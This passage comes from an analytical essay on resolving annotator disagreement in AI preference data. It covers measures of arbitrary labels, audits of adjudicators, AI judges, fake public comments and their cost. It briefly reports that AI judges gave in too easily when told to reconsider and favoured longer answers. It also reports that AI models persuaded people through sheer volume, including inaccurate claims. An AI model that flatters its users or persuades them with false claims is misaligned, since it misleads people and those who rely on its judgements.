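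Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. When principles conflict, they count how often an annotator sides with each one. Suppose safety and friendliness conflict on 100 pairs, and an annotator picks the safer answer on 85. They turn these win rates into a priority score for each principle, using the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. An 85% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 between the two scores.

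They applied these measures to two safety datasets, using 21 principles from an earlier public consultation and GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, human annotators went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset. In the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so 14.4% of the time when giving a general preference and 20.0% when judging helpfulness. In Anthropic's data, the annotators gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and conspiracy theories, but no principle took priority in every conflict.

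The 28.9% figure is the annotators' error rate only if GPT-4o applied each principle correctly and the list left out nothing important. If no principle covered drug interactions, the annotator who noticed the liver risk would count as arbitrary. The measure therefore mixes careless clicks with some of the objections most worth reading. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but only because the test compared it with its own judgements.

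Annotators' priorities can also get lost in training. The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained ordered 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. The small language models they then trained with those reward models ordered 44% to 71% of pairs differently, no better than before training. An adjudicator could therefore resolve every dispute correctly and still have little effect on the finished model.

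### Constraining a developer who may say no

If a developer must answer objections but may dismiss them, it could comply by sending polite refusals, since no court reviews its answers. Buyl and colleagues want developers to record discretionary decisions and the reasons for them, and to publish measures of discretion with their datasets and models. Such records could show, for example, that a company's adjudicators uphold most objections to excessive caution but hardly any to insufficient caution.

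*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes three rules for government agencies that use AI, which a developer could adapt. An agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. It would have to go through a new procedure if updating a system amounted to changing the rule it applies. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI against set standards, rather than because of its expertise. A developer would similarly keep a file on whoever judges objections, human or AI, and reconsider old dismissals after a major change of model or guideline. Outsiders would trust its dismissals only as far as an audit supported them.

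The auditor could check a random sample of dismissals instead of rereading them all. If 5% were mistaken, a sample of 100 would contain at least one mistake more than 99% of the time. But she should draw the sample herself and read the annotators' own words, since a summary by the developer might leave out the point the developer failed to answer. A bad result should also have consequences, such as an obligation to relabel the affected items. Auditing still works better for the liver warning than for the joke, where the auditor may just disagree with the developer.

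### AI models as adjudicators

An AI model could read every objection for very little money. But it might give in too easily, as many of the models in Wu's experiments did when he told them to reconsider. Early AI judges also tended to favour longer answers, even when the extra text added nothing. A developer can test its judge for such weaknesses by rewriting objections to be longer, more confident or more eloquent without changing the facts. If the verdicts change, the judge is responding to style. The developer should also include some false objections, because a judge that upholds everything would pass the first test.

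Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested automatic methods on a related skill, finding mistaken labels. On the VariErr labels, GPT-4 did best among these methods but still fell short of human annotators. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about the best current models.

Models that reason well aren't necessarily good at predicting how people will disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict what share of annotators would choose each label. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, trained on problems with checkable answers. On items that sharply divided annotators, the reasoning models did better in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons.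 For disputed chatbot answers, their predictions missed the true share by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for ordinary models that reasoned step by step before answering.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the ordinary model took people's different backgrounds into account. The reasoning model's approach could be useful for the liver warning, because the danger is the same whoever reads the reply, but it works poorly for the joke, where people's experiences may lead them to read the same guideline differently.

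Asking a model for a percentage worked better than sampling ten answers from it and counting them. So a developer can't assume that ten runs of one AI judge will disagree the way ten people would.

### Fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The largest broadband companies had secretly organised a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments. One college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

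Corcoran (2023) thinks such fakes do limited damage, because agencies don't have to verify who commenters are and can answer a form letter once (*Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*). About 94% of the net neutrality comments were duplicates, which left roughly 1.3 million unique ones. Weighing reasons has a real advantage here, since repeating a bad argument 7.7 million times doesn't make it any better. The attorney general was more worried, because fakes hide how popular a policy really is and attribute opinions to people whose names the campaigns stole.

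The advantage disappears if officials consider the total anyway. In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through the company CiviClick. Its staff contacted 172 of the supposed commenters, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Only five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the letters. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by GovTech, attributed the messages to an AI-powered platform. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in that campaign, so it is unclear whether AI wrote them.

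People can fake public comments without AI. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments that supported a proposed US rule on retirement accounts. The comments apparently followed five templates, and some carried the names of dead people.

Until September 2026, a commenter could inflate the total on the government's comment website without submitting fake comments. The form asked how many people an attached file represented and added the answer, up to 999,999, to the count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one total from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal that had received about 164,000.

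### Sorting comments with AI

*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that published comments on that website averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asked the public how agencies should process comments.

Corcoran expects AI to help by grouping duplicates, summarising views and estimating how much support each has. He thinks this would make agencies' decisions more accurate and easier for courts to review, but he warns that officials may give less thought to individual comments and minority positions. The software could also misread groups that use words in their own way. Former federal officials warn that judges could overturn rules that agencies made with AI's help, according to SEJ's *AI Push in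 Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

Automatic sorting can also restore the advantage of points that many annotators raise. Suppose the software misses 1 in 20 significant objections at random. If three people make the same point in different words and the errors are independent, the chance that it misses all three is 1 in 8,000. A developer who sorts annotators' rationales this way should have people read a sample of what the software rejects, especially points that only one annotator raised.

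### Fake votes and careless clicks

Votes are at least as easy to manipulate. If one group secretly controls 20% of the accounts in an annotation pool, it will hold a majority on only about 2% of randomly drawn panels of nine. But if honest annotators split evenly on an item, the group's side will win about 73% of the time.

Careless clicking makes majorities less reliable, even though it doesn't favor either side. In the jury theorem example with nine annotators, the majority's accuracy would fall from 83% to about 77% if a fifth of them clicked at random.

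A fake vote has its full effect as soon as the system accepts it, whereas a false reason has an effect only if it passes a check. However, AI might take a second to write a plausible false objection that takes a pharmacist ten minutes to refute. If somebody used AI to object to all 100,000 labels in a dataset, adjudicators would spend about 3,300 hours on the objections, at the screening and answering times assumed earlier. Annotators usually work under contract through known accounts, so a developer can limit how many objections each person makes more easily than a public comment website can.

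### When AI writes the objection

An annotator could also use AI to write one very persuasive objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance. In another experiment, an AI model's effect on donations to Save the Children was more than three times that of professional fundraisers.

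The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt their partner had made things up.

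This is a serious warning for anyone who wants reasons to decide labels. An adjudicator who judges by overall impression might uphold an objection because it makes 37 claims, without knowing how many are true. A word limit would help, and NVIDIA's 50-word limit on explanations may have had this benefit by accident. Asking for one main claim and a source would help more, because the adjudicator could then check the claim. AI can also help honest annotators who struggle to put a good point into words.

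The experiments tested online volunteers in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A pharmacist who has a reference book and isn't in a live conversation with an opponent should be harder to mislead. The experiments also don't show whether a large number of claims would sway an AI adjudicator.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But if a bad argument persuades an adjudicator to change a label, the label stays changed after the argument's influence fades.

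### What reading reasons costs

The VariErr study gives a rough idea of the labour involved. Each of its four annotators spent about 26 hours labelling 500 items and explaining the labels, then about 15 hours judging everyone's explanations, at about 28 seconds per explanation. That comes to 164 hours across all four annotators, or roughly 20 minutes per item.

The time a plain preference comparison takes depends on the length of the answers. If we assume one minute, four votes take four minutes, and the VariErr procedure takes about five times as long. The table applies these figures to 100,000 comparisons, using the earlier estimate that 24% to 39% of them are contested. The second row also uses the earlier estimate for a single adjudicator, which leaves out the time annotators spend writing.

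| Procedure | Hours of labour |
|---|---|
| Four votes on every item | 6,700 |
| Four votes, then one adjudicator for contested items | 7,500–8,000 |
| Four votes, then explanations and peer review for contested items | 14,500–19,500 |
| Explanations and peer review for every item | 33,000 |

The estimates for peer review are probably too low for chatbots, because the VariErr annotators read short texts, and checking a medical claim takes longer than judging a sentence. Still, cost is a weak objection to sending contested items to one adjudicator, which adds only 12% to 20% to the price of voting, though it is a much stronger objection to reviewing everything.

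The drawback of this saving is that a review of contested items can't catch a mistake that nobody disputes. If a developer drew four of the nine painkiller annotators at random, all four would prefer reply A 28% of the time, and nobody would review the label. The annotator who knows about the liver risk would be missing from 56% of such panels. In some of these, the annotator who dislikes A's tone would trigger a review, but she wouldn't mention the liver. A developer could reduce the chance of missing such mistakes by having a pharmacist check every answer about medicines, whether or not the annotators agree.
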